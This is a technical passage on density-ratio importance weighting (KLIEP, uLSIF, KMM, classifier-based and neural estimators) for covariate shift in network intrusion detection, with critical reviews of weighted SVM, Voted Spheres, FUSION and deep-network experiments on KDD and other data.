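With λ = 0, these are the true weights, 1/3 and 7. With λ = 0.1, they are 0.30 and 3.5. The penalty reduces A's weight by a tenth and B's by half because it has a larger effect when the source share is small. Rule 2 still has the lower weighted error, and rule 1's becomes lower only when λ is above about 3.3.

The penalty distorts the weights of rarer traffic more. If a kind of flow makes up 0.1% of source traffic and 1% of target traffic, its true weight is 10, but its estimated weight is about 0.1 with λ = 0.1 and 5 with λ = 0.001. Small samples still need some penalty, because twenty source flows have a 12% chance of including no B flow, and H then has no inverse.

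In the variant where 20% of target traffic is a kind, C, that the source lacks, the coefficient for C is 0.2/λ, which is 2 if λ = 0.1 and 20 if λ = 0.01. The function can score a C flow, but that score depends only on the penalty. When λ is small, the weights of A and B stay close to their correct values of 1/3 and 5, and average 0.8. An average well below 1 can therefore be a sign of missing overlap, although a large penalty also lowers it.

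### KLIEP

If ŵ is correct, multiplying it by the source density gives the target density. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, measure the error of ŵ by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true target density to this product:

∫ p_target(x) log [p_target(x) / (ŵ(x) p_source(x))] dx

Only the part containing log ŵ(x) depends on the coefficients, so KLIEP solves

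maximise Σ_j log ŵ(x′_j)

subject to Σ_i ŵ(x_i) = n, and α_ℓ ≥ 0 for every ℓ

The objective increases with the weights at target flows, and the constraint limits the total weight on source flows. Without the constraint, the objective could grow without bound. The problem has a single best value, which a program can reach by gradient ascent, restoring the constraint after each small step. Many coefficients end at exactly zero, which makes the weight function quick to evaluate. Researchers have tried an online version of the method on the KDD data.

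In the two-kinds example, KLIEP maximises 0.3 log a + 0.7 log b subject to 0.9a + 0.1b = 1, which again gives a = 1/3 and b = 7. If the missing kind C is added, the problem has no solution, because the coefficient for C appears in the objective but not in the constraint and can increase without limit. A solution does exist with Gaussian kernels, because they never reach zero. However, about 20% of the total weight then tends to go to the source flows closest to C, even if they are quite unlike it.

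To choose the width σ, KLIEP divides the target flows into, for example, five parts. For each candidate width, it fits ŵ to four parts and all the source flows, computes the average of log ŵ on the remaining part, and repeats this for each part. It then selects the width with the highest average across the parts. Because only the target flows are split, the procedure works even with few source flows.

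Sugiyama and colleagues explain that an operator cannot choose σ by comparing the final classifiers on held-out source flows, because estimating target error from the held-out error requires the very weights the operator is trying to choose. A score such as KLIEP's or uLSIF's avoids this circularity because it does not involve the intrusion labels.

### Ratios from a classifier

The classifier that tests whether source and target features differ can also supply weights. By Bayes' rule,

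w(x) = (n/m) × P(target | x) / P(source | x)

where n and m are the numbers of source and target flows used to train it. In the two-kinds example with equal samples, the correct probabilities of "target" are 0.25 for A and 0.875 for B, and the odds are 1/3 and 7.

These probabilities have to be accurate, because a classifier can separate the two kinds of traffic well and still produce wrong weights. A classifier that gave B a probability of 0.95 would have the same 80% accuracy, but B's weight would be 19. The operator should therefore choose the classifier's settings by the log loss on held-out flows, which penalises wrong probabilities. The operator also needs to score each source flow with a classifier trained without it, because a flexible classifier can overfit the source flows it was trained on and give them weights near zero.

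With logistic regression, the weight is an exponential, ŵ(x) = (n/m) exp(Σ_ℓ β_ℓ φ_ℓ(x)), so it is always positive. Random forests handle mixed flow features more easily, but their votes are often poorly calibrated, and a unanimous vote gives a weight of zero or infinity. In one example in *Locally Optimized Random Forests* (2019), the weights from a forest had a root-mean-square error of 0.355, compared with 0.139 for uLSIF.

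### Accuracy, tuning and cost compared with KMM

Kanamori and colleagues first tested the methods on data for which the true ratio is known. Source and target were normal distributions in up to 20 dimensions, with means one unit apart. The error of separate density estimates rose sharply with the dimension, and KMM with the median-distance width also did poorly. Logistic regression, KLIEP and uLSIF had much smaller errors. uLSIF was five to ten times faster than logistic regression, including the search for settings.

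They then trained small kernel models on nine public datasets, none of them network traffic, with 100 source and 500 target examples selected to create covariate shift. The table shows their average results separately for the five regression and four classification datasets. An error of 1 means no change from unweighted training, and computing times are relative to uLSIF's.

| Method | Output | Choice of kernel width | Error, regression | Error, classification | Time |
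|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate densities | Function | Cross-validation | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| KMM | Source weights only | Median distance | 1.34 | 0.97 | 3.50 |
| Logistic regression | Function | Cross-validation | 1.17 | 0.94 | 3.27 |
| KLIEP | Function | Cross-validation on target | 0.95 | 0.94 | 3.64 |
| uLSIF | Function | Leave-one-out | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The classification results matter more for intrusion detection, and the methods that fit a ratio directly perform similarly on them. KMM's poor average comes mostly from regression and from its kernel width. When Sugiyama and colleagues ran KMM with several fixed widths in the same experiment, a width of 0.3 gave an average classification error of 0.91, slightly below those of KLIEP and uLSIF, whereas a width of 1 made regression errors much worse.

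These gains are all below 10%, and Sugiyama and colleagues limited the final model to 50 kernels so that it would be misspecified.

The gap in computing time can be much wider than in the table. In a separate test, Kanamori and colleagues used the ratio to find outliers in 12 datasets. KMM took 751 times as long as uLSIF, and KLIEP took about 12 times as long as uLSIF. KLIEP found the outliers slightly more reliably than uLSIF.

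The least-squares approach and KMM are more closely related than their derivations suggest. Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama (2009), in *Condition Number Analysis of Kernel-based Density Ratio Estimation*, study a version of uLSIF with a kernel on every source and target flow. At the source flows, its solution simplifies to

ŵ = (K + nλI)⁻¹κ

with K and κ as in KMM. This is Cheng and You's unconstrained KMM formula, with nλ as the constant. Before any negative values are removed, the two methods give the same weights to the source flows. What the fitted function adds is a value for every other flow, and with it the possibility of cross-validation. If the true ratio belongs to the Gaussian kernel's function space, the function's error shrinks at nearly the rate 1/√min(n, m). That assumption is as strong here as it is for KMM.

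An independent comparison was less favourable to KLIEP and uLSIF. *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (Loog, 2021) tested both methods, using their developers' software, on 14 classification datasets after removing four-fifths of the examples from part of each source set. KLIEP returned no usable weights on four datasets because of problems with its optimisation. With small training sets, uLSIF also failed on four, because setting negative weights to zero left too few examples with nonzero weight to train the classifiers.

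Loog's own method needs no optimisation. It assigns each target flow to its nearest source flow, and a source flow's weight is the number of target flows assigned to it, plus one. With one of the two classifiers tested, this method performed best in 16 of 28 comparisons. Adding one prevents zero weights but brings the weights closer together. If the source has nine flows of type A and one of type B, and the target has three of type A and seven of type B, B's weight is on average 6 times A's, instead of 21 times without the added one. With ten times as many target flows, it is about 16 times. Loog reports no unweighted results, so we cannot tell whether any of the methods improved on ordinary training. Nearest-neighbour weights are still a quick check on a more elaborate estimate.

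### Neural ratio estimators

Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori describe a framework that covers logistic regression, KMM, KLIEP and LSIF. In its basic form, one chooses a convex function f and minimises

E_source[f′(ŵ)ŵ − f(ŵ)] − E_target[f′(ŵ)]

where E denotes an average over source or target traffic. Taking f(t) = t²/2 gives LSIF, and f(t) = t log t − t gives KLIEP with a penalty on the average weight in place of the constraint. For equal sample sizes, f(t) = t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t) gives logistic regression. Since ŵ can have any form, a neural network can replace the sum of kernels.

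A Gaussian kernel compares flows by a fixed distance, so irrelevant features can obscure the few that changed. A neural network can learn which combinations of features separate source from target, and because it trains on small batches, it can handle very large samples. Most neural estimators are source-versus-target classifiers, according to *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026). Others estimate the weights from a learned representation of each flow instead of its raw features.

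If no target flow exactly matches a source flow, a large enough network can lower the LSIF objective without limit by making ŵ enormous at every target flow in the sample and zero at every source flow, which leaves the weights useless. Kernel models with few centres and a penalty are less prone to this.

The choice of loss also matters when some ratios are very large. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) found that squared error generally did worse than the alternatives, possibly because it overfits the largest ratios. It recommends the negative-binomial and Itakura–Saito losses for such cases. The Itakura–Saito loss depends on relative error, so mistaking 100 for 110 adds no more to the loss than mistaking 1 for 1.1.

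Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, train a network with the LSIF loss and add conditions that the true ratio satisfies. The average weight over source data must equal 1, and the weighted source averages of selected features must equal their target averages. During training, a penalty and an adjustable multiplier for each condition push the network towards satisfying it.

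They first tested this on two normal distributions with means half a unit apart, using 10,000 examples from each. The unconstrained network matched the averages they checked, but its weights had a root-mean-square error of 0.127. Fixing the average weight reduced the error to 0.094, and matching the mean and mean square of the data reduced it to 0.080, still above their target of 0.05. The unconstrained network's error had been about 0.065 after 200 of its 2,000 training steps, before it began to overfit. Stopping early, based on the LSIF loss on held-out data, might therefore have helped at least as much as the constraints. With larger shifts, the network underestimated the highest weights.

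Enabe and Provasi's real data were bank marketing records from different periods and census records from five pairs of US states. Compared with unweighted training, weighting lowered the classifier's target error by 1.4% to 5.9% on four of the state pairs. In the move from Florida to Alaska, it raised the error by 1.9% to 5.9%, depending on the constraints. On five of the six datasets, the constrained network also met Enabe and Provasi's criterion of an error no more than 2% above those of KLIEP and uLSIF.

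That comparison is weak evidence about well-tuned kernel methods. Enabe and Provasi set the kernel width in KLIEP and uLSIF to the median distance instead of tuning it, although built-in tuning is the main advantage of both methods over KMM. The resulting weights were almost constant. Their effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would carry about as much information, was about 97% of the actual sample, so using them was almost the same as training without weights. A logistic-regression classifier produced much more uneven weights, with an effective sample size of 9% to 28%. The network beat this classifier on five of the six datasets, but Enabe and Provasi used the best of three network variants on each dataset, which favours the network.

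Kernel methods are still used alongside networks. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026), a study of learning decision rules from logged data, calls uLSIF one of the most standard methods and uses a public Python implementation. For flow records with a few dozen features, uLSIF with well-chosen settings is a sensible starting point, and a network is worth the extra work only if it has a lower ratio loss on held-out data.

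Estimating the weights with a neural network does not relax the assumptions behind weighting. Enabe and Provasi also computed an upper bound on target error that should have held in about 95% of runs. It held in every run on the three datasets where the share of positive labels barely changed. On the datasets where the share changed by 6, 14 and 42 percentage points, it held in 40%, 30% and 0% of runs, respectively. They attribute these failures to a change in p(y|x). This is plausible, but the share of positives can also change under pure covariate shift, because the mix of records changes. Errors in the estimated weights, or their limit of 5 on each weight, could also have contributed.

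## Weighted SVMs and other classical classifiers on intrusion data

An operator who has a weight for every source flow can use the weights in almost any classical classifier by multiplying each flow's training loss by its weight. Published tests on the KDD 1999 records report gains from this, but most are small or have other possible causes, so it is hard to tell whether weighting improves an intrusion detector.

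### The weighted SVM

Label attacks y = +1 and benign flows y = −1. An SVM computes a score f(x) = v·Φ(x) + b and calls a flow an attack if the score is positive. Training aims for y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 on every flow, and the amount by which a flow falls short is its slack, ξ_i. An ordinary SVM charges the same penalty C for each unit of slack. A weighted SVM charges C w_i:

minimise ½‖v‖² + C Σ_i w_i ξ_i

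subject to y_i (v·Φ(x_i) + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for every i

Most software solves the dual, an equivalent problem with one variable a_i for each flow:

maximise Σ_i a_i − ½ Σ_{i,j} a_i a_j y_i y_j k(x_i, x_j)

subject to 0 ≤ a_i ≤ C w_i for every i, and Σ_i a_i y_i = 0

The weights appear only in the upper limit on a_i. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to ξ_i to zero gives C w_i − a_i − μ_i = 0, where μ_i ≥ 0 is the multiplier for the constraint ξ_i ≥ 0, so a_i ≤ C w_i. The solution has v = Σ_i a_i y_i Φ(x_i), so a_i measures how strongly flow i influences the boundary. Flows beyond the margin have a_i = 0, and flows with slack have a_i = C w_i. In the two-kinds example, where A flows have weight 1/3 and B flows have weight 7, a misclassified B flow has 21 times the influence of a misclassified A flow.

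Suppose the detector is a linear SVM with a single feature, so it can set only one threshold. On office PCs (kind A), benign flows have the value 0 and attacks the value 2. On servers (kind B), benign flows have the value 3 and attacks the value 5. Half the flows of each kind are attacks. Kind A again makes up 90% of source traffic but 30% of target traffic, and kind B makes up the rest.

Without weights and with a large C, the SVM sets the threshold at 1. This classifies every A flow correctly but flags all the benign B flows, each with a slack of 3, for an average slack of 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. A threshold of 4 would classify B correctly but miss the attacks in A, for an average slack of 0.45 × 3 = 1.35. The weights change these averages to 1.05 and 0.45, respectively, so the weighted SVM moves the threshold to 4, and the target error falls from 35% to 15%.

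Doubling every weight in an SVM has the same effect as doubling C. The operator should rescale the weights to average 1 before comparing a weighted SVM with an unweighted one. Otherwise, any difference between them may come from a stronger or weaker penalty. Rescaling is necessary with KMM because its usual tolerance allows the average weight to be far from 1.

Ordinary cross-validation chooses the C that works best on source traffic. Kimura and Hino describe an importance-weighted version, which multiplies each held-out error by the flow's weight before averaging. They also describe a compromise between weighting and not weighting, which raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the weights 1/3 and 7 become 0.58 and 2.65, a ratio of about 4.6 instead of 21. This makes training more stable, but in the example above it leaves the threshold at 1.

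### When weighting an SVM changes nothing

If the classes are separable and C is large, no a_i reaches its upper limit, so the limits don't affect the solution. For example, with one benign flow at 0 and one attack at 2, the optimal a_i is 0.5 for both. With C = 100, any weights above 0.005 put the limits above 0.5, so the boundary stays halfway between the flows. But a weight of zero removes the flow from training.

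A Gaussian kernel can separate any set of distinct flows. With a large enough C, the weights therefore have no effect on a Gaussian SVM unless flows with identical features have different labels. In the four-value example, the SVM would classify every flow correctly with or without weights. On real traffic, where attacks and benign flows overlap, it would probably overfit.

A smaller C lets the weights affect the classifier again. The operator can check whether they do by counting the training flows with nonzero slack. If neither the weighted nor the unweighted SVM has any, the two are the same classifier, and comparing them cannot show whether the weights are good.

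### Logistic regression and trees

Logistic regression estimates the probability of an attack as p_i = 1/(1 + exp(−v·x_i)). With labels of 1 for attacks and 0 for benign flows, one step of gradient descent on the weighted log loss is

v ← v − η Σ_i w_i (p_i − y_i) x_i

where η is the learning rate. A flow with a weight of 7 moves v as far as seven copies of the flow would. Decision trees can use weights in much the same way, by adding up weights wherever they would otherwise count flows.

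### Voted Spheres on the KDD data

Farran and colleagues applied weighting to logistic regression and to their own classifier, Voted Spheres, which reads the training data only once. If a training flow lies inside existing spheres of its own class, the algorithm adds 1 to each sphere's count and discards the flow. Otherwise, it creates a new sphere centred on the flow, with a count of 1. All spheres of the same class have the same radius.

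To classify a new flow, Voted Spheres adds up the counts of the spheres that contain it, separately for attacks and normal traffic, and picks the class with the larger total. If no sphere contains the flow, it compares the counts of the nearest sphere of each class. In the weighted version, each training flow adds its importance weight, instead of 1, to the counts.

Farran and colleagues estimated the weights by dividing two density estimates. They split each of the 41 features into four bins and multiplied the bin shares together, as if the features were independent. Farran (2010), in *One-pass Algorithms for Large and Shifting Data Sets*, the doctoral thesis behind the paper, gives the formula:

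p̂(x) = Π_j (F_j(x) + 2) / (N + 8)

Here F_j(x) is the number of flows in the same bin as x for feature j, and N is the number of flows in the sample. Adding 2 to the count in each of the four bins keeps any bin's share from being zero.

This method is fast but crude, because it counts the same change several times when features are related. For example, four KDD features measure the rate of one type of connection error over different groups of connections. If all four always have the same value, a value that is twice as common in the target multiplies the weight by 16 instead of 2.

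The bins may also be a problem. Farran's worked example with two features gives a target density of 0.067, which is possible only if the target sample has its own bin edges. Bins of different widths hold different shares of the flows even where the densities are equal, so the ratio of their shares is not a density ratio. On the KDD data, this matters for any feature whose range differs between the two samples.

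For the main experiment, Farran and colleagues drew three samples of 20,000 records, each half normal connections and half attacks. They trained on one sample from the KDD training set, then tested on that same sample, on a second sample of other records from the training set, and on a third from the KDD test set, where the distribution differs. The table gives the accuracies in percent, with the variation between five repetitions.

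| Classifier | Records used for training | Other records from the training set | Records from the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted Spheres | 94.59 ± 0.1 | 94.35 ± 0.1 | 93.08 ± 0.4 |
| Voted Spheres, weighted | 94.59 ± 0.1 | 95.82 ± 0.1 | 94.30 ± 0.4 |
| Logistic regression | 88.13 ± 7 | 78.51 ± 24 | 56.60 ± 15 |
| Logistic regression, weighted | 88.13 ± 7 | 85.36 ± 13 | 80.07 ± 0.5 |

On the shifted records, weighting raised the accuracy of Voted Spheres by 1.2 percentage points and that of logistic regression by 23.5 points.

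The gain for Voted Spheres depends on the radii. The table uses 2.9 for attack spheres and 1.0 for normal ones. Farran also reports results for 21 pairs of radii on shifted data. Weighting raised accuracy for every pair, by 0.1 to 1.4 points and by 0.7 points on average. The best unweighted accuracy was 94.04% and the best weighted accuracy was 94.56%, so the gain shrinks to about half a point when each version uses its best radii.

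These accuracies also come from samples in which half the records are attacks. If the classifier misclassified attacks and normal connections at the same rate, an accuracy of 94.3% would mean a false-alarm rate of 5.7%. With one attack per thousand flows, 1.6% of alarms would then be real, compared with 1.3% for the unweighted classifier.

### Gains where there was no shift

Weighting also raised accuracy on the other records from the training set, by 6.9 points for logistic regression and by 1.5 points for Voted Spheres, which gained less on the shifted records. These other records come from the same distribution as the training sample, so the true weight is 1 everywhere and weighting should make no difference.

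Farran appears to have estimated new weights for each test sample. That would explain why the results on the training records did not change, because the source and target samples would have been identical and every weight exactly 1. For the other records from the training set, the weights could then reflect only chance differences between two samples from the same distribution.

Farran calls this gain "somewhat unusual" and attributes it to estimating the densities from a small sample. Sampling error can explain why the weights differed from 1, but not why wrong weights helped. Until the gain on unshifted data is explained, the similar gain on the test set is weak evidence that the weights corrected a shift. A useful control would be to shuffle the estimated weights among the training flows and retrain. If accuracy rose by as much, the gain could not be due to the match between weights and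 flows.

There is also reason to expect little benefit from weighting Voted Spheres. Attacks and normal connections with similar features have similar true weights, so weighting multiplies the attack and normal votes by about the same factor. It can change the result only where the spheres are wide enough for the weights to vary within them, or where a flow lies outside every sphere.

The KDD data contain a shift. Farran used Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to compare 32 numerical features on samples of 247,010 records. At the 5% level, 22 features differed between the training and test sets, while none differed between two halves of the training data. With samples that large, the tests would flag even very small differences.

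Results for Voted Spheres give a better indication of how much the shift lowers accuracy. Trained on the usual 10% extract of the training data, the classifier scored 94.03% on the official test set. When Farran pooled the two sets and redivided them at random, accuracy rose to 97.74%. Part of this 3.7-point gap comes from attack types missing from the official training set, and weighting the training records cannot supply them. The random split may also have put near-copies of the same records in both the training and test sets.

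Logistic regression appears to improve more, but the unweighted model does not seem to have trained properly. Its 56.6% accuracy is close to guessing on a balanced sample. On unshifted records its accuracy varied by 24 points around a mean of 78.5%, so at least one run must have been little better than guessing there too. A linear model with about 41 coefficients also should not lose ten points of accuracy between 20,000 training records and 20,000 others from the same distribution.

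Farran's thesis suggests a possible cause. The gradient printed there is that of a squared error,

2 Σ_i (p_i − y_i) p_i (1 − p_i) x_i

rather than that of the log loss. Suppose the model gives an attack a probability of only 0.01. The log loss multiplies that flow's features by −0.99, but the squared error multiplies them by about −0.02, so training hardly corrects the model's worst mistakes. The squared error can also have several local minima, whereas every minimum of the log loss is a global one. Farran and colleagues mention running the training several times to avoid local minima.

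They started each weighted run from the same random coefficients as its unweighted counterpart, which makes the comparison fairer. However, they do not mention rescaling the weights, so weighting may have changed the size of the training steps. The weights may therefore have helped by making up for a poor training procedure rather than by correcting a shift. Even with weights, logistic regression remained 13 points below unweighted Voted Spheres on the shifted records.

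A more convincing test would start from a conventional, fully trained model. *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* (Alalawi, 2026) examines the predicted probabilities of logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, both with matching training and test distributions and under the shift in each dataset's official split. Adding a weighted version of each classifier to that design would show whether weighting helps only under shift.

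Farran and colleagues' experiment also did not test changes in the share of attacks, because balancing the samples removed any label shift. The KDD sets have little label shift anyway.

### Histogram weights and KMM on 400 flows

KMM was too slow for samples of 20,000, so Farran and colleagues compared it with the histogram weights on samples of 400. On records from the KDD test set, the histogram weights lowered the accuracy of Voted Spheres from 92.9% to 90.9%, and KMM raised it to 93.8%. They recommend KMM for small samples and histogram weights for large ones.

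The evidence against using histogram weights on small samples is fairly strong. On unshifted records, where every true weight is 1, they lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 87.5%, or about 20 more errors in 400. Multiplying 41 ratios compounds their errors. If each ratio is typically off by 10%, independently of the others, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.9.

The evidence for KMM is weaker. Its gain of 0.8 points is about three records out of 400, while the standard error of an accuracy measured on 400 records is about 1.3 points. The five repetitions seem to have only reordered the same records, since unweighted accuracy on the training records was 95.75% every time. The reported variation of 0.2 points therefore leaves out differences between samples. The unweighted classifier also did slightly better on the records from the test set (92.9%) than on unshifted ones (92.4%),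 so these samples showed no visible loss of accuracy for KMM to correct.

Farran also compared how well the classifiers rank records, using the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random normal connection. In one run, KMM raised this probability only from 0.9612 to 0.9628.

KMM helped most on artificial data with two features and 200 points in each sample, where it raised the accuracy of Voted Spheres on the shifted points from 63.1% to 81.7%. Histogram weights raised it to 69.3%. But these data violate the covariate shift assumption, because Farran moved the centre of one class from (0, −1.5) to (1, −3) and the other from (1, 1) to (3, 0), which also moved the correct boundary between them. The weights helped here, but the theory of importance weighting gives no reason to expect them to help in other cases where p(y|x) changes.

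When the training sample was also used as the target sample, KMM slightly lowered accuracy, from 95.75% to 95.06% on the KDD records. Equal weights match the two means exactly in that case, so numerical error in the solver probably caused the drop. Farran advises using KMM only on data with a confirmed shift.

### Weighting in a continuous stream

All the methods so far compute the weights once, but traffic keeps changing. *An Adaptive Framework for Multistream Classification* (Chandra, Haque and colleagues, 2016) introduced a setting with two continuous streams, one of labelled source records and one of unlabelled target records. The two can change at different times. For instance, an operator might have a testbed that produces labelled flows and an office network that produces unlabelled ones.

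The MSC method estimates weights by KMM and classifies target records with an ensemble of SVMs. It tracks the classifier's errors to detect changes in the source stream, and the classifier's confidence to detect changes in the unlabeled target stream. Like KMM, the test for changes takes time proportional to the cube of the number of records in memory.

*Efficient Multistream Classification using Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, by Haque, Chandra and colleagues, replaces KMM with KLIEP in a system called FUSION. FUSION keeps up to 500 recent records from each stream and uses KLIEP to fit a weight function made of Gaussian kernels, one centred on each target record. It then trains a Gaussian SVM on the weighted source records, using a version of LibSVM that accepts weights.

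FUSION updates the weight function for each new record instead of refitting it. When a target record x′ arrives, FUSION drops the oldest kernel coefficient, multiplies the others by 1 − ηλ and gives the new kernel the coefficient η/ŵ(x′), where η is a learning rate, λ is a regularisation constant and ŵ(x′) is the current weight at x′. If that weight is low, the new coefficient is large and raises the weights of similar source records. FUSION then adjusts the coefficients so that the weights again average 1 over the source records. With η = 1 and λ = 0.01, older coefficients shrink by 1% at each update, so recent traffic has the most influence.

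The same function serves to detect drift. Haque, Wang and colleagues, in *FUSION*, a longer paper about the system, compare the current weight function ŵ_t with the function from the last full fit, ŵ_0, and retrain if

Σ_j ln(ŵ_t(x′_j) / ŵ_0(x′_j)) > −ln τ

where the sum runs over the target records in memory. They set τ to 0.0001, which makes the threshold 9.2. With 500 target records, an average rise of about 1.9% in their weights is enough to trigger retraining.

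The FUSION paper states that the false-alarm rate is at most τ. This would be true for two functions chosen in advance, but FUSION fits ŵ_t to some of the same target records that enter the sum, so ŵ_t may be higher on those records even without drift. The test also uses only features, so FUSION will keep its old classifiers if p(y|x) changes while the feature distribution stays the same.

After detecting a drift, FUSION refits the weights, trains a new SVM and adds it to the ensemble, which classifies by majority vote. If the ensemble is full, the new SVM replaces the one with the lowest average confidence on recent target records. Confidence is a substitute for accuracy, which cannot be measured directly without target labels, but a classifier can be confident and wrong on unfamiliar traffic.

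In the shorter paper, accuracy on 200,000 KDD records was 98.16% for FUSION and 94.36% for MSC. Both methods use importance weights, so this difference cannot show what weighting contributes. The longer paper adds an SVM and an adaptive Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows and changes as records arrive), both without weights. The table shows accuracy in percent on five of its seven datasets.

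| Data | FUSION (KLIEP weights) | MSC (KMM weights) | SVM, no weights | Adaptive tree, no weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD | 97.3 | 96.8 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| Electricity prices | 76.5 | 74.6 | 73.4 | 75.0 |
| Physical activity | 99.8 | 97.4 | 88.0 | 95.0 |
| Forest cover | 85.1 | 84.4 | 69.3 | 61.5 |
| Synthetic, fastest drift | 93.1 | 58.3 | 41.3 | 80.1 |

On the KDD records, FUSION was only 0.1 points more accurate than the unweighted tree, and MSC was less accurate than the tree. FUSION's lead over MSC shrank from 3.8 points in the shorter paper to 0.5 in the longer one. The ensemble had at most six SVMs in the shorter paper and two in the longer one, but Haque and colleagues do not explain why the results changed.

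FUSION beat the unweighted SVM by one point, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the unweighted SVM had no ensemble and used a different method to detect drift. MSC used KMM's common default settings, so tuning might have improved its scores.

FUSION's speed is a serious obstacle. It took 418 seconds to process 1,000 KDD records, about 2.4 per second, while the tree took 0.05 seconds. Faster hardware and code would help, but a busy network can produce thousands of flows per second.

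The experiment also had favourable conditions for weighting. Haque and colleagues divided the KDD records into batches and chose source records from each batch with probability

exp(−‖x − x̄‖² / (2σ²))

where x̄ is the average record in the batch and σ the standard deviation of the distances from it. Typical records were therefore more likely to enter the source stream, and unusual ones the target stream. Because this probability depends only on the features, p(y|x) stays the same. They also shuffled the records so that no new attack types would appear later in the stream. An operator who moves a detector to another network has neither guarantee.

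Weighting had little room to improve Haque and colleagues' KDD results, because the unweighted classifiers already scored above 96%. The task was to assign each record to one of 23 classes. In the usual 10% extract of the KDD training data, normal traffic and two kinds of flooding attack make up about 98% of the records, so a classifier can have high overall accuracy and still do poorly on the other 20 classes. Haque and colleagues do not report recall for each class.

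*Multistream Classification with Relative Density Ratio Estimation*, by Dong, Gao and colleagues, includes a baseline that the FUSION papers lack, an ensemble of unweighted SVMs, but uses no intrusion data. On forest cover, the unweighted ensemble had an accuracy of 70.8%, FUSION 82.7% and MSC 86.0%. The two weighted methods rank in the opposite order in the table above.

Their own method scored 91.0%. It replaces the importance weight with a relative one,

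r(x) = p_target(x) / (β p_target(x) + (1 − β) p_source(x))

where β is between 0 and 1. This weight can never exceed 1/β, so a few records cannot dominate training. In the two-kinds example from earlier sections, β = 0.5 gives weights of 0.5 and 1.75 instead of 1/3 and 7, and rule 2 still has the lower weighted error (5.4% against 6.2%). Dong and colleagues adjust β automatically as the streams change. With β fixed at 0.05, their method scored 87.7%.

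These results are better evidence that weighting itself can improve an SVM ensemble, but the shift was unusual. Dong and colleagues estimated the density of every record and put those with the lowest densities in the source stream and the rest in the target stream, with one source record for every nine target records. If they followed this rule strictly, the two streams occupy separate regions of the feature space and the overlap condition fails. The gain would then come from favouring the source records closest to the target rather than from an accurate density ratio.

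## Using the weights in neural networks

Importance weights add only one multiplication per flow to a neural network's loss calculation, but their effect often fades as training continues. A network that can fit every training flow does not have to accept more errors on one kind of traffic to reduce errors on another, so weighted and unweighted training can end with nearly the same decision boundary. The weights still matter if training stops early or if the network cannot fit every flow.

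### The weighted loss in mini-batches

A network f_θ with parameters θ uses the same weighted loss as any other classifier. Averaging it over all source flows at every step would be slow, so training draws a mini-batch of b flows at random and uses only their gradients:

θ ← θ − (η/b) Σ_{i in batch} w_i ∇ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

where η is the learning rate. Averaged over random batches, this equals a step on the full weighted loss.

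In *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020) rescaled the weights to average 1 within each batch, which makes the step slightly biased. In the two-kinds example, about 3% of batches of 32 contain no B flow, and rescaling gives the A flows in them a weight of 1 instead of 1/3. Over all batches, B's share of the weight averages about 65% instead of the correct 70%. Rescaling once over the whole training set avoids this bias.

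Another option is to draw flows with probability proportional to their weights and use the ordinary loss. If the weights average 1, the expected step is the same as with a weighted loss, but the noise differs. A weighted batch of 32 has about three B flows, each counted seven times, whereas a batch drawn by weight has about 22, each counted once. If the gradients of all flows vary about equally, the weighted batch is as noisy as a batch of six drawn by weight. Sampling is therefore better when some weights are large, but it adds no information because it repeats the same few B flows more often.

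Class-frequency weights look similar to importance weights in code, but they correct class imbalance rather than covariate shift. If 10% of source flows are attacks, the usual formula gives each attack a weight of 5 and each benign flow a weight of 0.56, so that both classes contribute equally to the loss. These weights depend only on the source labels, so they would be the same for every target network. They also give an attack on a server the same weight as an attack on an office PC, even if one is far more common in the target. A gain from class-frequency weights is therefore not evidence that weighting corrects covariate shift.

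### Why the effect can vanish

Suppose there is one benign flow at 0 and one attack at 2 on a single feature, and the attack has 21 times the benign flow's weight. A linear detector with the score v(x − t) flags any flow above the threshold t. The margin of a flow is its score, with the sign reversed for benign flows, so it is positive when the detector is right. For large margins the log loss is close to exp(−margin), and the weighted loss is about

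exp(−vt) + 21 exp(−v(2 − t))

For a given v, this is lowest at

t = 1 − ln(21) / (2v)

With v = 2 the threshold is 0.24, with v = 5 it is 0.70, and with v = 50 it is 0.97. Because the two flows are separable, training can always lower the loss by increasing v, and the threshold drifts towards 1, where unweighted training would also put it. The drift is slow because v grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from v = 5 to v = 10 takes about 150 times as many steps. Importance weights similarly have no effect on an SVM trained on separable data with a large C.

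Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, seem to have been the first to show this in realistic networks. They trained an image classifier to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other and repeated each run from nine random starting points.

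Early in training, the importance weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), they had no clear relation to that number. Networks trained with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of test labels on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their starting points. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the 82% is based on majority votes over nine runs, which smooth out random differences.

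Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. Practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme importance weights its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. A detector trained for a few epochs may therefore still reflect its importance weights.

These experiments used class weights, whereas importance weights vary within each class. The theory in Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, covers both, because it allows any fixed weights between 1/M and M for some constant M. For a linear classifier on separable data, they prove that weighted training approaches the same maximum-margin boundary as unweighted training. After t steps, the remaining difference is at most of order 1/log t, and the weights affect only the constant factor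 in this bound.

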